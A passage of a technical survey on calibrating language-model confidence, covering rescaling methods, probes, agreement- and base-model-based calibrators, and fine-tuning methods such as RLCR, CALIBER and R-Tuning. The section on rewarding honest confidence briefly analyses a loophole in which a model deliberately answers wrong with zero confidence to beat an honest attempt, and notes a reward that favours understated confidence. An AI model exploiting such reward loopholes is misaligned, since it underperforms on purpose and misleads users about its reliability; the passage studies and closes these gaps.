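This loss is large when a confident score turns out wrong, so an overconfident model gets a $T$ above 1. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a fitted temperature as a baseline for small open models. On TriviaQA, the fitted temperature cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.023 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.341 to 0.090 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

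For multiple-choice questions, the usual version divides the logits $z$ of all the options by $T$ and then applies the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ doesn't reorder them, so the chosen option stays the same. But the ranking of questions by confidence can change slightly. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.58 on a two-option question and 0.60 on a four-option question, where the other three options get about 0.13 each. At $T = 2$ these become 0.54 and 0.41, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

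#### Platt scaling

Dividing log-odds by $T$ can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a model as overconfident as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was about open conjectures. Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which shifts every score up or down:

$$s' = \sigma(a\,x + b).$$

Here $x$ is the raw score or its log-odds. When $x$ is the log-odds, $a = 1$ and $b = -2.64$ convert that model's average estimate, 0.617, into its success rate, 0.103. Setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ gives temperature scaling.

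#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Let $v_1 < \dots < v_m$ be the distinct scores among the graded answers, with $n_j$ answers at score $v_j$, of which a share $\bar{y}_j$ are correct. The method finds the values $c_j$ that solve

$$\min_{c_1 \le \dots \le c_m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j(\bar{y}_j - c_j)^2.$$

For example, 40 graded answers might include ten at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Accuracy falls as the score rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the method pools those two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, 0.65. The new scores are 0.4, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9.

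This flexibility requires enough labelled data. When Dhar and colleagues fitted isotonic regression with only 5 to 15 labelled examples per prompt, the average ECE was still 11.1%, compared with 18.1% without calibration. Zollo and colleagues fitted it on 400 questions and found that it rescaled token probabilities better than temperature scaling, Platt scaling or simple binning.

#### What rescaling can't do

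Rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged if the rescaling function always rises with the score. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may raise or lower AUROC slightly. In experiments by Zollo and colleagues, isotonic regression lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, and AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647.

A user can get around this limit by fitting a separate function for each subject, because the same score can correspond to different accuracy in trivia and tax law. Some answers from the two subjects then change places in a mixed list, which can improve AUROC. The improvement comes from adding the question's subject, which the original score didn't contain.

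### Classifiers with several inputs

A classifier can take many such inputs at once. Logistic regression, the simplest kind, gives each input $x_j$ a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Bigr).$$

Two answers can both have a token probability of 0.9 even though one matches nine in ten fresh samples and the other matches three in ten. A classifier that uses both token probability and agreement between samples can separate them. Zhao's XGBoost model is a more flexible classifier of this type.

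A calibrator can also use text as its input. APRICOT (Ulmer et al., 2024) trains an auxiliary language model to predict from the text whether another model's answer is correct. It doesn't need token probabilities or hidden states, so it suits hosted models. The auxiliary model doesn't have to know the right answer, because it can learn, for example, that the answering model does well on questions about capital cities and badly on those about minor footballers. However, Dhar and colleagues point out that users have to retrain it for every answering model.

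A comparison by Zollo and colleagues suggests that the text of the question and answer carries much of the signal that simple classifiers use. They trained logistic regressions on either the answering model's own hidden states or the vectors that a separate 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-4B-it, computed from the question and answer. The average AUROC was 0.708 with the model's own states and 0.705 with Gemma's vectors. For those models and questions, a user without access to the answering model's internals could have flagged wrong answers almost as well. Both figures are modest, though, and a larger classifier with more training data might extract more from the hidden states.

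### One calibrator for many tasks or models

Grading a new set of answers for every task and model soon becomes a lot of work. Two calibrators are trained on many tasks in advance to reduce this work.

Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues (2024), learns to predict a suitable temperature for a new task. It takes a language model's hidden states as input, so each model needs its own Thermometer.

Dhar and colleagues designed CalibFormer to work on new models as well. It uses the labelled examples in a classification prompt to test the language model. As the model reads each example, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels before it reaches the correct one. A model that gives its top label a 95% probability every time but is right on only half the examples is probably also overconfident about the real question.

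At each position in the prompt, CalibFormer takes five numbers:

- the highest label probability;
- the second-highest label probability;
- whether the previous prediction was right;
- the probability $g$ that the previous correct label received;
- the squared error $(1-g)^2$.

For instance, if the previous correct label received 0.3, the last two inputs are 0.3 and 0.49. A small transformer with 0.61 million parameters takes the whole sequence as input and returns the probability that the final prediction is correct. The inputs don't depend on the number of labels, the subject or the language model's internals.

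Dhar's team trained the calibrator on three open models and ten tasks. They ignored its errors on the first five positions so it had to learn from the run of successes and failures instead of memorizing how hard each training task was. They also randomly altered some of the probabilities and labels to imitate models that were better or worse calibrated than those three.

The table gives average ECE, in percent, for models and tasks not used to train CalibFormer. The prompts contained randomly chosen examples. The middle column gives results for the better of two ways of fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt.

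| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The temperature alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in every row. Using a transformer matters little, since logistic regression on summaries of the same inputs had an average ECE of 5.7%, compared with 5.4% for CalibFormer. A CalibFormer given only the model's confidence and its record of right and wrong predictions reached 5.5%. Predicting a temperature, as Thermometer does, gave a worse ECE (7.5%) than predicting the confidence directly. Training across many tasks seems to contribute more than the design of the network.

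CalibFormer can worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On a set of Amazon reviews, with prompt examples chosen to resemble the question, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 4.3% to 6.3%. CalibFormer needs access only to the model's token probabilities, but it also needs correct labels for the examples in the prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, so users can't apply it as it stands to flag wrong answers to open questions.

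### Probes on hidden states

A typical probe on an open-weight model takes the state $h$ at the last token of the answer, because only that state can reflect the whole answer, and passes it through two layers:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\bigr).$$

The function $\phi$ is simple and nonlinear, and training sets the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. Once the language model has processed the answer, the probe adds almost no computation.

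SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), is an early probe of this kind. They trained it on True-False, a collection of statements that people had labelled as true or false. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, repeated the method on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 training statements. The probe had an AUROC of 0.902 on 1,000 other statements from the collection. A method without training, which compared the model's probabilities for "It is true that" and "It is false that" before each statement, had an AUROC of 0.548. The hidden states evidently held information about truth that was missing from those probabilities. The probe did much worse on answers to ordinary questions.

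How well a probe works depends on which layer's states it uses. In a test of another probe on Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.52 with states from the first layer, 0.80 from the middle layer and 0.76 from the last. Averaging the states of all the tokens gave 0.77, less than using the last token alone.

Zollo and colleagues got more modest results from a few graded answers when they fitted a supervised probe to nine open reasoning models. For each of 36 combinations of model and dataset, they used 200 graded answers to train the probe and 200 to rescale its output. The probe's average AUROC was 0.732, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities, and ECE fell to 0.051. Unlike rescaling alone, the probe improved the ranking of answers, but it still ranked many wrong answers above right ones.

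Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a calibrator to predict whether a chatbot's answer is correct, then used that prediction to control how confidently the chatbot words its reply. For a doubtful answer, the chatbot might say "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney". This warns readers without requiring them to interpret a number, but the warning is only as reliable as the prediction.

### Calibrators trained on agreement

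A user can avoid grading answers by training the calibrator to predict something that correlates with correctness and is easier to obtain. One candidate is whether the model would give the same answer again.

#### PINOSE

PINOSE, Zhang and colleagues' method, trains a probe on labels based on agreement among a language model's own answers. The model first writes a large number of questions, imitating a few that people supplied, and answers each one nine times. It then compares the answers in pairs and judges each pair consistent, neutral or inconsistent. It does this seven times with different worked examples in the prompt, so the 36 pairs for each question require at least 252 judgements. A majority vote labels an answer "true" if it mostly agrees with the others and "false" if it mostly conflicts with them, and the method drops cases without a clear majority. The probe learns to predict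 these labels from the hidden states of the model's middle layer.

All this work happens once, before deployment. Afterwards, each answer needs only one pass, which took about 0.024 seconds in their tests. SelfCheckGPT with nine samples took 2 to 2.5 seconds.

The probe was also more accurate than comparing samples, the method it was meant to replace. On Llama-2-7B's answers to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, its AUROC was 0.80 on Natural Questions, 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on WebQuestions, while SelfCheckGPT's was 0.77 on all three. Zhang's team suggest that this is because the probe learns from inconsistencies across thousands of questions, while SelfCheckGPT uses only the samples for one, and because hidden states contain more information than the text does.

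Training the probe on 1,000 questions from the test dataset still worked better than training it on 5,000 from the other two datasets. The probe needed about 3,000 machine-written questions to beat those 1,000 on WebQuestions, 6,000 on Natural Questions and 10,000 on TriviaQA. If a user has a log of real questions but no grades, those questions are therefore more useful for training than the same number of machine-written ones.

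#### Two answers per question

Zollo and colleagues show that a calibrator doesn't need many samples of each answer. Their method, BASC, draws two answers to each question and records $B = 1$ if they agree and $B = 0$ if they don't. One such result shows very little about a single question. But if 200 questions have a score near 0.9, and the second answer matches the first on 140 of them, then answers with that score have an average repeat rate of about 0.70. In symbols, let $S$ be the unknown chance that a fresh answer would match the first one, and let $U$ be any score for the first answer. Then

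$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U].$$

Isotonic regression on the pairs $(U, B)$ estimates this average, so it can rescale a score without grades. In real use, the model answers each question once. The same data can also train a classifier, which gives a new ranking as well as a new scale.

The table shows averages over the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The two classifiers trained on agreement used five answers to each training question.

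| Method | Graded answers used | Answers needed in use | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, rescaled to agreement | None | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on agreement | None | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Classifier on Gemma's vectors, trained on agreement | None | 1 | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on grades | 400 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
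| Agreement with 100 fresh samples | None | 101 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Training a calibrator on agreement among resampled answers gives most of the benefit of training it on 400 graded answers. Actually resampling each question still ranks answers far better than any single-answer method here, so it is the better choice when the user can generate the extra samples.

#### What agreement has to measure

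For a calibrator of this kind to work, agreement has to match accuracy at each level of confidence. If $C$ is the confidence it reports and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled questions grows. Zollo's team prove this without assumptions about the score, but the guarantee is weak at practical sizes, so the evidence that the method works well comes from the experiments. Their bound is proportional to $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln n}$, which is about 0.90 for $n = 400$, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

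More unlabelled data can't shrink the second term, the gap between agreement and truth. A self-consistent error has $S$ near 1 and $Z = 0$, so it makes reported confidence too high. Correct answers that the model gives only some of the time make it too low. These two effects can cancel within a group of answers and produce a low ECE, while the repeated errors keep their high scores. PINOSE's labels have the same weakness because they mark repeated errors as true. Its probe can catch such an error only if the error's hidden states happen to resemble those of answers that vary.

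### Calibrators that use a base model

Because base models tend to be better calibrated than their post-trained versions, several methods use the base model in place of grades.

#### Scoring with the base model

BaseCal scores the finished model's answer with the base model. Its simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the question $x$ and the answer $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to the base model and averages the probabilities that it gives to the answer's tokens:

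$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This requires running a second model of the same size. Once trained, BaseCal-Proj avoids that by using a learned linear map from the finished model's last hidden states to those of the base model. The base model's output layer then converts the mapped states into probabilities. Training the map requires questions and both models, but no graded answers.

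Tan and colleagues report these ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| Temperature fitted to graded answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

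On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model is nearly as good as graded answers for training the calibrator. On the other three datasets, using it halves the error but leaves a gap of 0.19 or more, too large for the score to be used as a probability. The assumption that the base model is well calibrated fails on those datasets, and a user without graded answers could not tell.

When Tan's team fitted the temperature on one question-answering dataset and tested it on another, ECE rose by 0.089 on average for the same Llama model. BaseCal-Proj did as well on new datasets as on its own, but its error on some of them was already large.

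They also report that answers scoring above any threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 are more accurate with BaseCal-Proj than with the model's own probabilities. This comparison favours the method that gives lower scores, because fewer of its answers pass the same threshold. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of accepted answers would show whether BaseCal-Proj ranks answers better.

#### Fitting a temperature to the base model

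For multiple-choice questions, a user can fit an ordinary temperature for the finished model to the base model's probabilities instead of to grades. The fit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It has trouble with questions where the two models rank different options first. Suppose the finished model gives option B a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives option A 0.7. No temperature can raise A above B, so the closest match is 0.5 for each, which requires an infinite temperature. Because all questions share one temperature, enough questions like this would flatten every score.

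DACA, a 2025 method, keeps only the questions on which both models choose the same option, because a calibrated base model's probability is then a reasonable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. But the models often disagree. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports median disagreement rates of 28.9% on the medical questions of MedMCQA and 46.7% on the mathematics problems of MathQA.

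SupportCal keeps those questions but gives them less weight. It minimizes

$$\frac{\sum_n w_n\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_n^{\text{base}} \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_n/T)\bigr)}{\sum_n w_n},$$

with $w_n = 1$ when the models agree. When they disagree, the weight is the product of two numbers. One is the base model's probability for the finished model's choice, divided by its probability for its own choice. The other is the average of the same ratio over a few other base models. If the base model gives 0.3 to the finished model's choice and 0.5 to its own, the ratio is 0.6. If the other base models average 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.3. Sharp contradictions therefore count for little and near-ties count for more.

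Average ECE on MedMCQA was 31.9% for the uncalibrated models, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. On MathQA the figures were 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%. DACA achieved most of the reduction on both datasets. On tweet sentiment classification, ECE was still 15% or more with either method. SupportCal, like DACA, produces a single temperature, so it can't improve discrimination much.

#### When two models contradict each other

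Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, ask when using a reference model is guaranteed to improve another model without any graded answers. They assume that the reference model is calibrated and look for contradictions between the two models.

In their example, two models forecast whether an investment will double in value. One, the reference, always gives 50%. The other gives 10% in half the cases and 70% in the rest, an average of 40%. If the reference is calibrated, half the investments double, so the other model's forecasts are ten points too low on average. The smallest correction that fixes this, measured by squared distance, adds ten points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two groups, provided they average 50%.

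Kong's team prove that a correction with guaranteed improvement exists exactly when no pattern of outcomes could make both models calibrated at once. If such a pattern exists, the user has no evidence of an error to correct, even if the model is badly wrong.

The tests used three models of about 8 billion parameters, with the base versions as references. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral-3-8B. Both results were better than those from a temperature fitted to graded answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, while the fitted temperature reduced it to 0.036.

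Good calibration alone doesn't make a model a good reference. The Llama base model was the best calibrated of the three, with an ECE of 0.021, but Kong and colleagues note that it gave low confidence to an unusually large share of questions, which carries little information. In the extreme case, a reference that always gives 50% can correct another model's average confidence but can't show which answers deserve more confidence.

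#### Limits on the choice of base model

Methods based on base models have so far worked on short answers and multiple choice. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. This fits the earlier finding by Nakkiran's group that written reasoning disturbs the calibration of base models too. Companies also seldom offer the base versions of their hosted models. When the base version is unavailable, agreement between the hosted model's answers is the more practical substitute for grades.

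Even when a base model is available, the user needs to know whether it is calibrated on their questions. Kong's team suggest checking this with a small set of graded answers. The user could also fit a temperature directly to those answers, which is probably a better use of them if there are a few hundred. With only a few dozen, a fitted temperature is unreliable, and the base model may be safer to rely on.

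## Fine-tuning the model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning trains the answering model itself, rather than a separate calibrator, to report confidence that matches how often it is right. The model can report its confidence as a percentage in its text, as the probability of a particular token, or as "I don't know". A written percentage suits users who can see only text, since they need no second program to produce it.

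### What training changes

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right seven times. One option is to train it to state a confidence of 0.7 after all ten answers, which teaches it which questions it tends to get wrong. Another is to train it to state 1 after each right answer and 0 after each wrong one. The model can then also learn to spot signs of error in the answer itself, such as a shaky step in its reasoning. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, training on ones and zeros also leads the model to state 0.7.

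Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in $W$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged.

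After training, the operator can add the change to $W$ permanently, or keep it separate and switch it on only when the model judges an answer it has already written. With the second option, the training can't alter the answers. Most of the methods below train answers and confidence together, so accuracy can change too.

### Early work

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to answers were poorly calibrated. One of its remedies was to fine-tune the models to give the right answer a higher probability than the other candidates. This works only when there is a list of candidates.

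Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. The target was GPT-3's own accuracy on questions of the same type, so if it got 60% of a certain kind of subtraction question right, the target was 60% for every question of that kind. They trained it on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers. It remained moderately calibrated on these new tasks, though they all still consisted of short arithmetic questions.

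Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), also trained a score called P(IK), for "I know". They added an extra output, or head, to the model and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They made the labels by grading many sampled answers to each question. P(IK) worked well on the kind of questions used for training and partly generalized to others, but it was poorly calibrated on new tasks. A system can use such a score to warn a user before the model generates an answer. The score can't be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because both get the same score.

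### Rewarding honest confidence

The GPT-3 experiment needed a target percentage for every training example, but reinforcement learning only needs each answer marked right or wrong. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, a program marks the answer, and a formula computes a reward from $q$ and the mark. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For this to produce calibrated confidence, the average reward must be highest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules. One example is the Brier score, used as a penalty.

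If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the squared error is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ otherwise. The expected penalty is

$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only at $q = p$, so the penalty is smallest there. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. A reward for correctness alone averages $p$ whatever the stated confidence, so it doesn't move $q$ towards $p$.

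Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, given everything the model can tell about the question and answer. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones minimizes the penalty by always stating its overall accuracy. Like the constant score of 0.6 on the ten answers, this confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to flag the wrong ones.

Using the Brier penalty alone also leaves a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 pays nothing, while an honest attempt with $p = 0.7$ costs 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

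$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

When the stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that the answer is right, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If the bonus is too small, a deliberate error can again score higher than an honest attempt. With a bonus of half a point for a correct answer, an honest attempt with $p = 0.4$ would average $0.2 - 0.24 = -0.04$, while a deliberate error stated with zero confidence would average 0. The log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, allows this however large the bonus is, because the loss has no upper limit. With a bonus of 1, an honest answer at $p = 0.5$ averages $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while the deliberate error still averages 0.

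### Results on familiar and new questions

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. For each training question, the model wrote 32 responses, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the same question. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. This run required grading 640,000 answers, which was practical only because a program did it by comparing strings. The researchers trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection.

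The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone, and with a classifier trained to grade the correctness-only model's answers. The classifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. "New" is the average over six other benchmarks for HotpotQA and five for Big-Math.

| Training questions | Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
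| HotpotQA | Correctness only, plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Big-Math | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Big-Math | Correctness only, plus classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

RLCR made calibration almost perfect on HotpotQA, with an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the model trained only for correctness. On new benchmarks, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, roughly half that of the correctness-only model but seven times its own error on familiar questions. Its ranking of answers held up better than its calibration.

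Training on mathematics carried over less well to new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.60 is only weakly useful for flagging wrong answers. A classifier trained with squared error came close to RLCR on these benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57. The stated confidences could also be inconsistent. When the HotpotQA-trained model gave several different answers to a new question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1, although at most one could be right.

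The written analysis accounts for a small part of the gain in calibration. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on new benchmarks. Its average HotpotQA response also shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### A second team's results

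In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained RLCR models on Big-Math to compare them with their own method. For Qwen2.5-7B, they measured an ECE of 0.22 on mathematics, more than twice the original figure, though their average also included three sets of competition problems. The RLCR models were also less accurate on mathematics than models trained for correctness alone, by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These losses may be larger than necessary, because researchers promoting a rival method have little incentive to tune the older one carefully.

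RL-ARC asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward for a right answer falls when the two differ, and the reward for a wrong answer falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. On new benchmarks, the three models had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.19 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR.

Some of this improvement may come from simply lowering the numbers, because the added penalties mean that honest confidence no longer earns the most. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the reward is highest at

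$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.58 when $p = 0.7$. A model trained to understate its confidence will look better calibrated on any benchmark where it would otherwise be overconfident, and worse where it would not.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model has more information about its answer after reasoning at length than before. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The target for the first confidence is the share of all responses to the question that are right. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight responses are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the six right responses and 0 for the other two. This combines the idea behind P(IK) with the reward used in RLCR.

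Training the two together was difficult. All the responses to a question share one earlier target, so if the model also states nearly the same earlier confidence each time, the rewards barely differ and GRPO has little to compare. In initial trials, the earlier confidence collapsed to a few values. Finlay and colleagues avoided this by first training the earlier confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

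The training used Big-Math problems, and RLCR and other methods were retrained under the same conditions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence stated after the answer. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

| Benchmark | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
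| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The Big-Math figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the team used the same 1,000 test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. The team did not use the other three benchmarks to choose versions, and CALIBER's ECE was lower than RLCR's on all three.

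CALIBER's better calibration didn't always come with a better ranking of right answers above wrong ones. For the smaller model, its AUROC was slightly below RLCR's, at 0.585 versus 0.601 on GPQA and 0.809 versus 0.814 on TriviaQA. A user of that model who could grade a few hundred answers from these subjects might get much of CALIBER's benefit by rescaling RLCR's scores. For the larger model, the ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.618 to 0.731 on GPQA and from 0.808 to 0.857 on TriviaQA.

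The remaining error is largest on SimpleQA, whose obscure questions the models answered correctly only about 5% of the time. With the larger model, CALIBER's ECE was 9% lower than RLCR's on SimpleQA, compared with 81% on GPQA. CALIBER's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger one. Always stating 5% confidence would have scored better, at about 0.05. The models had learned from mathematics problems they could often solve, and they did not lower their confidence far enough on questions they almost never got right. DCPO, a method that blends the two kinds of target into one confidence, had a slightly lower ECE (0.374) than CALIBER on SimpleQA at 30 billion parameters, though its confidence ranked answers less well.

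On the new benchmarks, the smaller model adjusted its confidence in the right direction on average, but only slightly. It raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the start and end of a right answer, and lowered it by 3.6 points for a wrong one.

To test whether the pairing of targets matters, the team swapped them, training the earlier confidence on the answer's grade and the later one on the share of right answers. With the smaller model, swapping made little difference on Big-Math but raised ECE from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. The differences were also large at 30 billion parameters, but the swapped version of that model had 400 warm-up steps instead of 100, which may explain part of them.

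### Training the token probabilities

Fine-tuning can also improve the signals that untrained methods read, without teaching the model to write a percentage. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the conference ICLR 2026, propose an uncertainty-aware loss for this purpose. It compares the model's most probable token at each position with the token in a reference text. Let $C$ be the positions where the two match and $M$ those where they don't, $p_i$ the probability of the model's top token, and $H_i$ the entropy of all its token probabilities at that position. The loss is

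$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} p_i \ln(\tanh H_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}(1-p_i)\ln(1-\tanh H_i).$$

The function $\tanh$ maps the entropy to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong token with a probability of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.4 adds 0.87 to the sum for mismatches, while one with a probability of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.5 adds only 0.04. Training therefore makes the model less certain where it picks the wrong token and more certain where it picks the right one. This training needs reference answers but no graded answers. Because a correct answer in different words counts as a mismatch, the loss can also make the model less certain of good paraphrases.

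Krishnan and colleagues applied the loss with LoRA, training less than 1% of the parameters. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the AUROC of perplexity for Llama-2-7B was 0.74 with the new loss, compared with 0.63 for both the original model and one with standard fine-tuning. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.75 for the original model, 0.69 after standard fine-tuning and 0.77 with the new loss.

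The gain was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the result for perplexity rose from 0.82 to 0.84. For Llama-2-13B on the same questions, unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, did slightly better than the new loss. Users still have to read token probabilities or draw samples to get a confidence score, so with a service that returns only text, this training helps only if they draw samples.

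### Training a model to abstain

Some methods train the model to decline a question it is likely to get wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

1. The original model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares its answers with the reference answers.
3. The program adds "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
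4. The model trains on the resulting text.

The unsure examples contain a correct answer followed by an expression of doubt, so the model learns mainly to recognize questions it would have got wrong, as with P(IK), and less about what a wrong answer looks like.

The model answers and then states its confidence by completing the sentence "I am". Three LLaMA-type models trained this way refused between 87% and 99% of questions that have no valid answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. Ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. These test sets contain only questions that should be refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

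Average precision, which is like PR-AUC but for finding right answers, is a fairer measure because it also counts the right answers a model doubts. On unfamiliar subjects in MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77% after R-Tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning raised that model's score from 64% to 77% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78% to 75%.

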